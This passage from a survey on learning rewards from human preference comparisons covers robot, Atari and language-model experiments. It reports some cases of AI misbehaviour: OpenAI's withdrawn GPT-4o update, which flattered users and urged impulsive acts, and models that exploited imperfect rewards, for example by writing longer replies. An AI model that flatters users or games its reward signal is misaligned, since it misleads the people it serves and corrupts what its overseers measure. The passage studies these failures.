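A method that works with a simulated expert may fail with a person, because people's errors may not follow any of the formulas built into the simulation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues gave the first strong evidence that people's preferences could be used to train agents on large problems. Akrour and colleagues had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and features that a programmer had chosen by hand. Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks to control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play Atari video games from the screen image. Most of the preferences came from contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm.

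### Hours of answers in place of a reward

For each question, a contractor watched two clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractor could pick one, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The learner counted a tie as half a preference for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers.

The learner fitted three neural networks to the answers, each to a different random sample. It held back about 37% of the answers to check each network's predictions. It put the three predicted rewards on the same scale and used their average as the reward. To choose questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most, which is a form of the disagreement rule.

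In the robot tasks, the researchers asked a quarter of the questions at the start, about an untrained agent, and asked the rest less and less often as training went on. They also removed hints about the goal by blacking out the score on the Atari screens and no longer ending an episode when a robot fell over.

| Task | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | Contractors (one of the researchers in two tasks) |
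| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| One-legged robot: repeated backflips | 900 | The researchers |
| Running robot: move forward on one leg | 800 | The researchers |
| Racing game: stay level with other cars | About 1,300 | The researchers |

The last three tasks had no ready-made reward, and the first two each took less than an hour of answers. Contractors needed three to five seconds per question, or between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, the answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25. They concluded that asking fewer questions would save little money.

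### People compared with programs and with the true reward

In the robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 answers from a simulated expert that never erred did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

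People did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk. The contractors had been instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped more than the original reward's bonus for staying upright.

The Atari results varied more. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained by people beat one trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns a reward, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

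In both tasks where people did best, their answers departed from the hidden reward in a helpful way, which a simulated expert answering from that reward can't do. But each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results average three or five runs, so a difference in any one task could be luck.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues then switched off parts of the method one at a time. They used simulated answers, so the results show how the learner works but are little evidence about people.

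Choosing questions by disagreement was not reliably better than choosing them at random, and in some tasks it made the agent perform worse. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer.

Collecting all the answers before training hurt performance much more. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips never showed, and the reward model has to extrapolate. In the table-tennis game Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

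Clips worked much better than single frames. A longer clip taught the learner more per question but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time they took to judge grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

In another experiment, the learner received the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. An exact total contains more information, but it worked much worse in the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the networks had trouble predicting them. In the Atari games, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

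### Designing the scene as well as the question

Christiano and colleagues could ask only about clips their agent had produced. *CRED* removes this limit for tasks that a computer can simulate. The learner draws several sets of reward weights that fit the answers so far and finds the best trajectory for each set. It then picks the pair of trajectories that should reveal the most about the weights. It also searches for the environment where such a pair would reveal the most, for example by moving objects on a table or changing a road from grass to gravel.

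The researchers tested this with 25 people recruited on a university campus. In one task, a robot arm had to carry a cup of coffee across a table without passing over electronics. In the other, a delivery robot had to avoid crossing asphalt roads. Every participant used three methods and answered six questions per task with each. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned reward and the true one, so 1 is perfect. The table gives medians.

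| Measure | CRED | Most informative pair of random trajectories, in random scenes | Trajectories close to the current best policy, in one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage was statistically significant on every measure except accuracy at the table against random trajectories. A few participants had very different results there, perhaps because they didn't follow the instructions.

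In the delivery task, random trajectories in random scenes were about as accurate as CRED with a simulated expert, but clearly less accurate with people. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder to interpret. A simulated expert can compute the reward of a route that misses the destination, but a person may not know how to judge it.

The accuracy figures also depend on reward weights that the participants never saw. Participants knew that the robot should avoid asphalt and that grass might use more energy, but the researchers scored the learned reward against exact weights of −5 for asphalt and −2 for grass. A participant who considered grass worse than −2 would have counted as less accurate.

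### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* tested whether it helps to tell the expert what the learner is unsure about, in a user study with 12 people. A simulated robot carried a mug of coffee. Its demonstrations had neglected one feature that mattered, the distance to either a laptop or a person. Participants answered ten questions for each case in four versions of the method. Two versions discarded what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected feature, so that the questions concentrated on it. Two versions asked the participant to focus on that feature.

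Both changes led to better behaviour after ten questions, and they helped more together than separately. The request to focus also made the questions easier and reduced the workload, but participants did not rank the versions that included it significantly higher. One participant liked having a cue, while another wasn't sure how much weight to give the feature relative to everything else.

In simulations with one neglected feature, asking the expert to focus on that feature helped at first but then made the learned behaviour worse, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. The user study stopped at ten questions, so it could have missed a later decline. People may also benefit more from the request than the simulated expert, which already attends to every feature perfectly. The study also took as known which feature the demonstrations had neglected,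 whereas in practice the robot would have to infer this and could be wrong.

The researchers also compared the workload with that of 12 other people who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Comparisons were much less physically demanding than demonstrations, scoring 3.8 against 31.7. Without physical demand, the workload scores were 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be chance, so comparisons did not clearly reduce mental effort.

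Unlike the PreferenceEKF test with crowd workers, neither study included randomly chosen questions, so neither measures how much time well-chosen questions save an expert.

### The questions people find hardest

A learner that queries the pair it is least sure of often picks two nearly equal clips, which a person may find impossible to judge. To measure how quickly this becomes a problem, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, showed five people a video of a four-legged robot walking with the right body height and tilt, then 105 pairs of other clips. For each pair, the participants chose the clip closer to the video or said they couldn't decide.

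For the most similar pairs, people were unable to choose about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. Everyone could judge every pair once the difference was about as large as that between a robot that matches the video and one that stands 16 cm too high and tilts by more than 3 degrees. This was an easy version of the task, since the correct behaviour was on the screen throughout.

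Suppose a learner asks 100 of the hardest questions and gets about 40 choices. If 80% of those choices are right, each provides at most 0.28 bits, for a total of at most 11 bits. Kadokawa and colleagues measured seven seconds per answer, so the 100 questions would take almost 12 minutes. In the same time, 100 clear questions could provide up to 100 bits, but only if the learner could not have predicted the answers.

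The best question is therefore one where the person is sure of the answer but the learner is not. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, describe an early rule that missed this distinction. It selected questions whose two answers seemed equally likely, and often showed people nearly identical trajectories. Choosing the question expected to give the most information about the reward avoids this. Bıyık and colleagues also recommend letting people answer "about equal", from which the learner can infer that the two rewards are close.

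Kadokawa and colleagues address this problem by producing behaviour that is easier to compare. After each update of the reward model, their learner trains a new policy from scratch so that it doesn't just repeat the previous policy's behaviour. A second network learns from past "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs a person could judge. The agent then receives a bonus for behaviour that a person could tell apart from that of earlier policies.

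The experiment measured the reduction in questions using a simulated expert that refused to judge any pair of clips that differed by less than a set amount. At the strictest setting, the method without the bonus needed more than three times as many questions as the method with it. Methods that took both clips from a single policy did not learn the task within 2,000 questions. The setting came from the test with five people, but no person trained a robot this way.

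*CLARIFY* (2025) trained agents to control a simulated walking robot, using 100 human answers per run. People could judge more of the pairs it selected for clarity than of the pairs an earlier method selected, and they judged them more accurately. There were only three runs, so the experiment is better evidence about the quality of the answers than about the trained policies.

### Judging the outcome or the decision

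A person can also answer confidently and still mislead the learner, if the learner assumes that the person adds up rewards but the person judges decisions instead, as Knox and colleagues propose. They score each clip by its regret, which is how much its actions reduce the best total reward the agent could still have earned. When transitions are predictable,

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

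where V is the highest total reward available from a state onwards. The link function stays the same, but the expert now tends to prefer the clip with less regret.

Suppose a robot in a corridor loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
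| Steps still needed afterwards | 3 | 7 |
| Best possible total, including the clip | −5 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

An expert who judges decisions prefers A 98% of the time. If the learner assumes this, the true reward fits the answers exactly.

If the learner assumes instead that the expert adds up rewards, it has to reject the true reward, under which the expert would choose A and B equally often. To explain why the expert chooses A 98% of the time, the steps in A must earn 4 more in total than the steps in B, or 2 more per step. Rewards of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away would fit, and the agent would still go to the goal. Rewards of 2 and 0 would fit equally well, since they differ only by a constant, but the agent would then earn the most by pacing the corridor for ever. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the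 consequences of this kind of mistake.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that an expert judged by regret when the expert judged by penalties alone. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second contains a penalty, so an expert judging this way would prefer the first, and the learner would conclude that driving at the wall was the better decision.

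Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's preferences, using 1,812 answers from 50 people about a delivery van on a grid. The participants first learned the rewards as amounts of money, such as $50 for a delivery and −$50 for hitting a sheep. The average logarithmic penalty per answer was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss, equivalent to giving every chosen answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither predicted them well, partly because the answers included ties.

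With between 18 and 90 answers, a learner that assumed preferences were based on regret found a nearly optimal policy more often than one that added up rewards, but with 181 or more, both always found one. Knox and colleagues had added a second round of questions specifically to help the learner that added up rewards, which otherwise did worse than acting at random.

### Training people to fit the model

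A researcher can change the preference model to fit people's answers or ask people to answer as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried the second approach with the same delivery game. The table shows whether each change moved people's answers significantly towards the intended model.

| What changed | People per group | Towards added-up reward | Towards regret |
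|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each clip's reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People practised the calculation in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People practised it in one game, then judged another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Only the question's wording changed | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

The first change is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true reward. The last, rewording the question, takes almost no effort. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards adding up rewards, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" made no significant difference. People's answers may already have been close to the regret model. In the second game, untrained people fitted the regret model better than trained people fitted the added-up reward.

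These changes usually improved the learned rewards too, but when people practised adding up rewards and answered about the same game, the learner more often ended up with a poor policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what such answers can identify, even when people follow the model.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told the contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. This closely resembles the wording that made people more likely to add up rewards, so it may have helped the contractors' choices fit the formula. Nobody tested the same tasks with a different question.

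Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. Their participants had learned the goals from the researchers minutes earlier, so the experiments couldn't show whether the training would also change what someone wanted from their own robot.

### Fatigue and disagreement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why training people to use regret in one game failed to carry over to a second. Participants had to learn a demanding calculation and then a new set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. This evidence is indirect because self-reports don't show how many wrong answers fatigue caused, but it suggests that a more accurate model of preferences can be a poor one to teach.

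Christiano and colleagues list disagreement between contractors as one possible reason why human answers were less efficient in the Atari games. Their learner pooled the answers as if they came from one person. Suppose one contractor always prefers the faster robot and another always prefers the steadier one. If each answers half the questions, the two robots win equally often, and the learner rates them as equally good. It would do the same if neither contractor had a preference. Recording who gave each answer would distinguish the two cases, but would not settle whose preference the robot should follow.

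People can also disagree with the reward that the experimenter uses to mark their answers. *Residual Reward Models* reports that when five volunteers compared robot clips, most of them preferred the clip with less reward in some of the close cases, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They did so even though the screen showed each clip's true reward as a tiebreaker. A benchmark counts these answers as errors, even though they are correct for someone who wants the robot to move gracefully.

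### What small studies can measure

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested two tools, one for comparing groups of clips and one for comparing pairs. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used each tool for 21 minutes to train a one-legged robot. The group tool produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the group tool would occur 17% of the time, and the paper does not claim statistical significance. If the group tool were better in 70% of sessions, a study would need about 50 sessions to have a good chance of showing it.

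Small studies can detect large effects, such as the benefit of focused questions in *Asking Smarter Questions*, especially when every participant tries every version. But most of these studies also gave people a goal and scored their answers against it, a limitation that more participants would not fix. This makes accuracy measurable, but it leaves out people who have only a vague idea of what they want, or who change their minds after seeing what the robot can do. Christiano and colleagues' backflip task had no reward to check against, so the researchers could only watch the robot and judge for themselves.

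The sessions were also short. CRED's participants answered six questions per task with each method, so their answers can't show how accuracy changes over the 5,500 questions that an Atari game required.

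## Language models: what training on preferences has shown

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, treat this as an MDP with the following terms:

- state: the prompt and the tokens written so far;
- action: the next token;
- transition: the new token joins the end of the text;
- trajectory: the complete reply;
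- reward: the hidden quality of the reply, which raters judge.

Many papers simplify this by treating a whole reply as one action.

The transitions are known in advance and involve no chance, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. The model therefore needs no episodes to learn where its actions lead. It can also start from any state, because a programmer can supply any text. The transitions do involve chance when the model talks with a person or uses a tool, because the next state then depends on the person's or tool's response.

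The number of possible replies remains a problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 replies of 100 tokens. The model mostly writes replies that it already considers likely, so if an excellent reply is very unlikely, raters never see it. Xie and colleagues prove that this can happen with only two possible replies, when the model draws both replies in each comparison from its current policy. For some starting policies, there is a fixed chance that the model stays at least 1/8 short of the best policy throughout the first e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If β is 0.01, this is about 134,000 rounds.

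### Preferences without a separate reward model

Several of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO fits the language model to the raters' answers without training a reward model first. It relies on the formula for the best policy under the penalty, in which a reply's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Solving this for the reward gives

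r = β × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt, so the model's own probabilities imply a difference in reward between the two. DPO adjusts those probabilities until the implied differences fit the raters' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

For example, suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, so a rater should prefer the first reply 53% of the time. If raters actually prefer it 73% of the time, training has to multiply the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's by about 22,000. Xie and colleagues point out that the formula no longer holds for each trajectory when transitions are random, so DPO would need changes for such environments.

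### New replies and new answers

DPO originally learned from a fixed set of comparisons, which is known as offline training. In online training, the model keeps writing new replies, and either the expert or a reward model compares them. Having a reward model compare them takes no more of the expert's time than offline training.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared an offline and an online learner that had the same fixed set of comparisons. The offline learner trained its policy on them directly. The online learner used them to train a preference model, which it then used to judge new replies from its policy. A separate preference model stood in for the true reward when measuring the results. On four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, the online learner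 usually did better at the same distance from the starting policy. It also had the better peak result on every dataset.

Tang and colleagues then found that more varied replies, better replies in the fixed set and larger policy networks did not explain the gap. The offline policies were better than the online ones at predicting which of two replies would win, but worse at writing replies. The offline learner did improve when it used comparisons of replies similar to those the starting model would write. Both learners eventually got worse as they moved away from the starting policy, because they were optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true reward.

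Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how recent the replies used in training need to be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and varied how often they replaced the model writing the replies with its latest version. They trained separate models for open-ended requests, where a reward model judged the replies, and for mathematics, where a program compared the final answer with the correct one.

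| DPO training | AlpacaEval (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) | Math500 (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Replies from a model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Replies from a model updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

Another language model judges the replies to the test prompts in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval and Math500, updating every ten steps worked almost as well as updating every step. Updating less often would help if the experts were people, since they could answer a batch of questions between updates.

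Online training improved the chat model, but it would have required more human comparisons than training on a fixed set. The model trained on 1,000 prompts for up to 1,500 steps, going through all the prompts every 32 steps. If people had judged a new pair of responses for each prompt on every pass, they would have made up to about 47,000 comparisons, compared with 1,000 for a fixed set with one pair per prompt.

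### Choosing which replies to compare

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, measured how many answers a learner can save by choosing the replies. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate replies to each prompt, and the learner picked two for the expert to compare. The learner estimated rewards with ten small neural networks, and the differences between their estimates showed how uncertain it was. The main rules were:

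- passive sampling: ask about two replies drawn at random from the model;
- infomax: apply the disagreement rule to the networks' predictions;
- double Thompson sampling: pick a network at random and take the reply it rates highest, then pick networks again until one of them prefers a different reply.

Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passive queries with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that Infomax kept seeking information whether or not it helped to identify the best replies. Lindner and colleagues had argued the same for robot tasks.

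The learner needs fewer queries but more computation. Choosing 3,000 pairs takes 300,000 candidate replies, while 30,000 passive queries take only 60,000. The experiment also left Gemini Nano unchanged. At test time it again wrote 100 replies, and the reward model picked one. The result therefore shows how quickly a reward model can learn to choose among replies the language model can already write.

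Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model too. They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, another Google model, and 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. They compared four learners:

- The offline learner collected all its answers on replies from the starting model, and then trained.
- The periodic learner retrained after every 25,600 answers and used the new model to write the next replies.
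- The online learner updated its reward model and language model after every 64 answers.
- The information-directed learner did the same, but wrote 16 replies to each prompt and asked about the pair on which its 100 reward estimates disagreed most.

The information-directed learner used fewer than 20,000 answers to match what the offline learner achieved with 200,000. Even if each answer took only ten seconds, this would reduce the raters' work from about 556 hours to less than 56.

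One example prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of replies was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing and give a rater little reason to prefer either. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

This learner used nearly the same rule as infomax, which had done badly in the earlier experiment. One likely reason it did better is that the language model improved during training, so the 16 replies were ones it might soon give to users. In 2024 the candidates all came from an unchanged model, and infomax could keep selecting poor ones for feedback. Asghari and colleagues did not report a test of double Thompson sampling, so it may still be the better rule.

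They also had to stop online training from collapsing, as earlier versions did after a number of batches. Their training signal for a reply is its estimated chance of beating the other reply, minus one half. A reply with a 70% chance gets +0.2, and the other gets −0.2. They added a small positive number to both signals, which prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

The paper also projects that a million chosen queries would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold reduction. This projection extends two curves fitted to experiments that used at most 200,000 answers, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

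### Smaller gains on open models

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds a term to DPO that lowers the probability of replies drawn from a fixed comparison policy, such as the starting model. This encourages the model to try other replies. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, and another model of the same size served as the expert. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, while DPO scored 27.3 and 24.9 with the same number of comparisons. Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change such results by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

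XPO also got similar results to an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt, using only two replies per prompt, a quarter as many. If the experts were people, the reduction in comparisons could be larger, since finding the best and worst of eight replies can take ten comparisons, while choosing between two takes one.

Zhang and colleagues started from the same model and tested their bonus for pairs unlike those in past comparisons. After three rounds, their method scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.1 for the method of Chen and colleagues, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. The reported variation was about 0.6 or 0.7 points. (XPO's score is higher here than in Xie and colleagues' own test, which used a different expert.)

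On general prompts, Zhang and colleagues' method had a win rate of 89.5% after two rounds, while DPO reached 91.2% after three. The bonus did not make up for the missing round, which suggests, as a rough estimate, that it reduces the number of answers needed by less than a third.

The source of the replies also mattered. After three rounds, the average reward was 0.21 when Zhang and colleagues drew both replies from the current model, and −2.63 when they drew one from the previous round's model and the other from the starting model. The starting model's replies probably lost too easily for the preferences to reveal much, as in Li and Yan's example with a poor starting policy.

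| Experiment | Model | Saving from chosen queries |
|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano, unchanged | About 90% of 30,000 answers |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Over 90% of 200,000 answers, including the gain from online training |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 75% of generated replies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Less than a third of answers |

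The two largest savings are measured against learners that asked only about replies from the starting model. Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compared their methods with versions of DPO that already updated the model between rounds, which left less to gain. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) presents a method meant to save computing time as well as answers. The method updates the reward model from each new answer instead of refitting it to all the answers so far, and the paper tests it on Llama 3 with both passive and chosen queries.

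### Models in the role of expert

The expert in all four experiments was a model. In the two Google experiments, it was a reward model that had learned from people's comparisons, and a program drew each answer from the Bradley–Terry formula. The learners assumed the same formula, so these tests share a weakness with Wilson and colleagues' 2012 study.

The expert used by Dwaracherla and colleagues agreed with 75.5% of people's choices in a test set of helpfulness comparisons. When it answered the same question twice, it gave the same answer only about 62% of the time. The researchers interpret this as disagreement among many raters, since one person would rarely be so inconsistent.

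In both Google experiments, the expert that answered the questions also scored the final results, so a learner would get credit for picking up the expert's peculiar tastes. The AlpacaEval scores avoid this problem because the judge is a different model, though it is still a model and not a person. Needing fewer answers also matters less when the expert is a program that can judge replies easily than when the experts are human raters, and none of these experiments used human raters.

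In *SYNACT*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) had a model correct an agent's decisions rather than compare replies. The agents carry out tasks with several steps, such as querying a database or helping a retail customer. Claude Opus, a stronger model, makes the corrections in place of a human specialist.

The agent attempts each training task eight times. The learner looks for a state where the attempts diverged and measures how much information the choice of action gives about the final result. The score is 1 bit if four attempts took one action and reached one result, while the other four took another action and reached a different result. The score is 0 if all eight reached the same result. The learner sends the highest-scoring decisions to the expert, which writes a short rule for the agent. The score doesn't depend on which result is correct, so the learner can find important decisions even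 when every attempt fails.

Across 16 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round, and by 11.7 points at the best of up to ten rounds. Liu and colleagues compared methods of choosing decisions in eight combinations. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points when they used their score and by 8.2 points when they chose at random. Under their final test procedure, however, they could not distinguish the methods after one round.

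The tests also depended on an observed reward. The agent made a second attempt, with the rule available, only if the benchmark marked the first as a failure. In ordinary use, someone or something else would have to tell the agent that it had failed. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a human specialist would write equally useful rules.

### How companies gather preferences

Two companies have described collecting human preferences in rounds. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the preference models and language models about once a week with new human preference data. Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes collecting more than a million comparisons in weekly batches. Collecting in rounds lets raters judge replies from recent versions of the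 language model, which keeps the reward model accurate for what the language model currently writes.

Neither company described choosing questions by how informative the answers would be. Meta drew the two replies from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling, which made the replies more diverse but took no account of what the reward model had already learned. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues called passive sampling typical of current systems. In 2025, Li and Yan wrote that most implementations still collected preferences only once.

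These sources describe published methods, and companies may also use unpublished ones. The Google experiments do not show that Google chooses questions this way when it trains its products.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

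The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

Adding an extra signal can change which reply scores higher, depending on its weight. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering reply 0, while user ratings do the reverse. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.7 and the flattering one 0.3. If its weight falls to 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although the scores from each signal are the same as before.

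OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the new reward signal, it mostly measured whether users liked the replies. OpenAI never observed whether a reply was good for the user. A person may like encouragement to make a bad decision, and the harm may appear only weeks later, if at all. The testers' doubts were the only evidence from a different source, and OpenAI gave them less weight.

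A company's own account is good evidence of what it changed, which tests it ran and why it made a decision, especially when the account is unflattering, but it is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and included no experiment that removed only the user ratings. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have the ratings or the training system.

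Research papers from companies can have a similar limitation. Asghari and colleagues gave their four learners the same prompts and expert, so their comparison is much more informative than a product announcement. But they took the prompts from an internal collection and say they did not intend "to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results", so other researchers can't easily check whether a better offline learner would reduce the tenfold saving.

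### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check each of the model's replies and reward it directly, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so no expert has to compare replies. Lanchantin and colleagues tested how training with these rewards affects performance on open-ended tasks, and how training on open-ended tasks affects performance on checkable ones.

| Online training on | Math500 | Arena-Hard |
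|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Maths, checked by a program | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on the reward model's scores alone made the model worse at maths. Its replies also tended to grow longer, because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. Training on both kinds of task kept almost all the gain in maths and gave a better chat score. The chat improvement may not come from the mixture, since the mixed run used 150,000 prompts and the run with only open-ended requests used 1,000.

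A checked reward covers only what the program checks. Lanchantin and colleagues left out multiple-choice problems, because a model can pick the right option without useful reasoning, and proof problems, because their program could only match final answers. Other programs can check proofs written in a formal language. A problem also gives DPO no training signal when all the replies to it are right or all are wrong. In the mixed training, this ruled out roughly half of the maths problems in each batch.

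Choosing what to try can still help when automated tests supply the feedback. Zhang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write pairs of programs, then ran both programs on test cases and labelled the one that passed more as preferred. These labels don't record whether the better program passed one extra test or all of them. Their method raised the share of easy problems solved at the first attempt from 56.1% to 62.5%, while DPO reached 57.6%. On medium problems, the share rose from 3.8% to 18.8%, compared with 14.5% for DPO.

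In 2026, open-ended conversation, advice, summaries and creative writing still mostly can't be checked automatically, because they have no single correct answer. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model for all their prompts, including writing and generating ideas, and Zhang and colleagues used one for general chat. Some of those prompts didn't need a reward model. For instance, Asghari and colleagues' example of a winning reply answers a multiple-choice arithmetic question, which a program could have marked.

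In many tasks, a program can check only part of the work. It can test whether code gives the right output, but it can't fully test whether another programmer will find the code easy to maintain. In a customer service task, it can check that the agent recorded the correct refund, but judging whether the agent treated the customer well still requires a person or a model trained on people's judgements.
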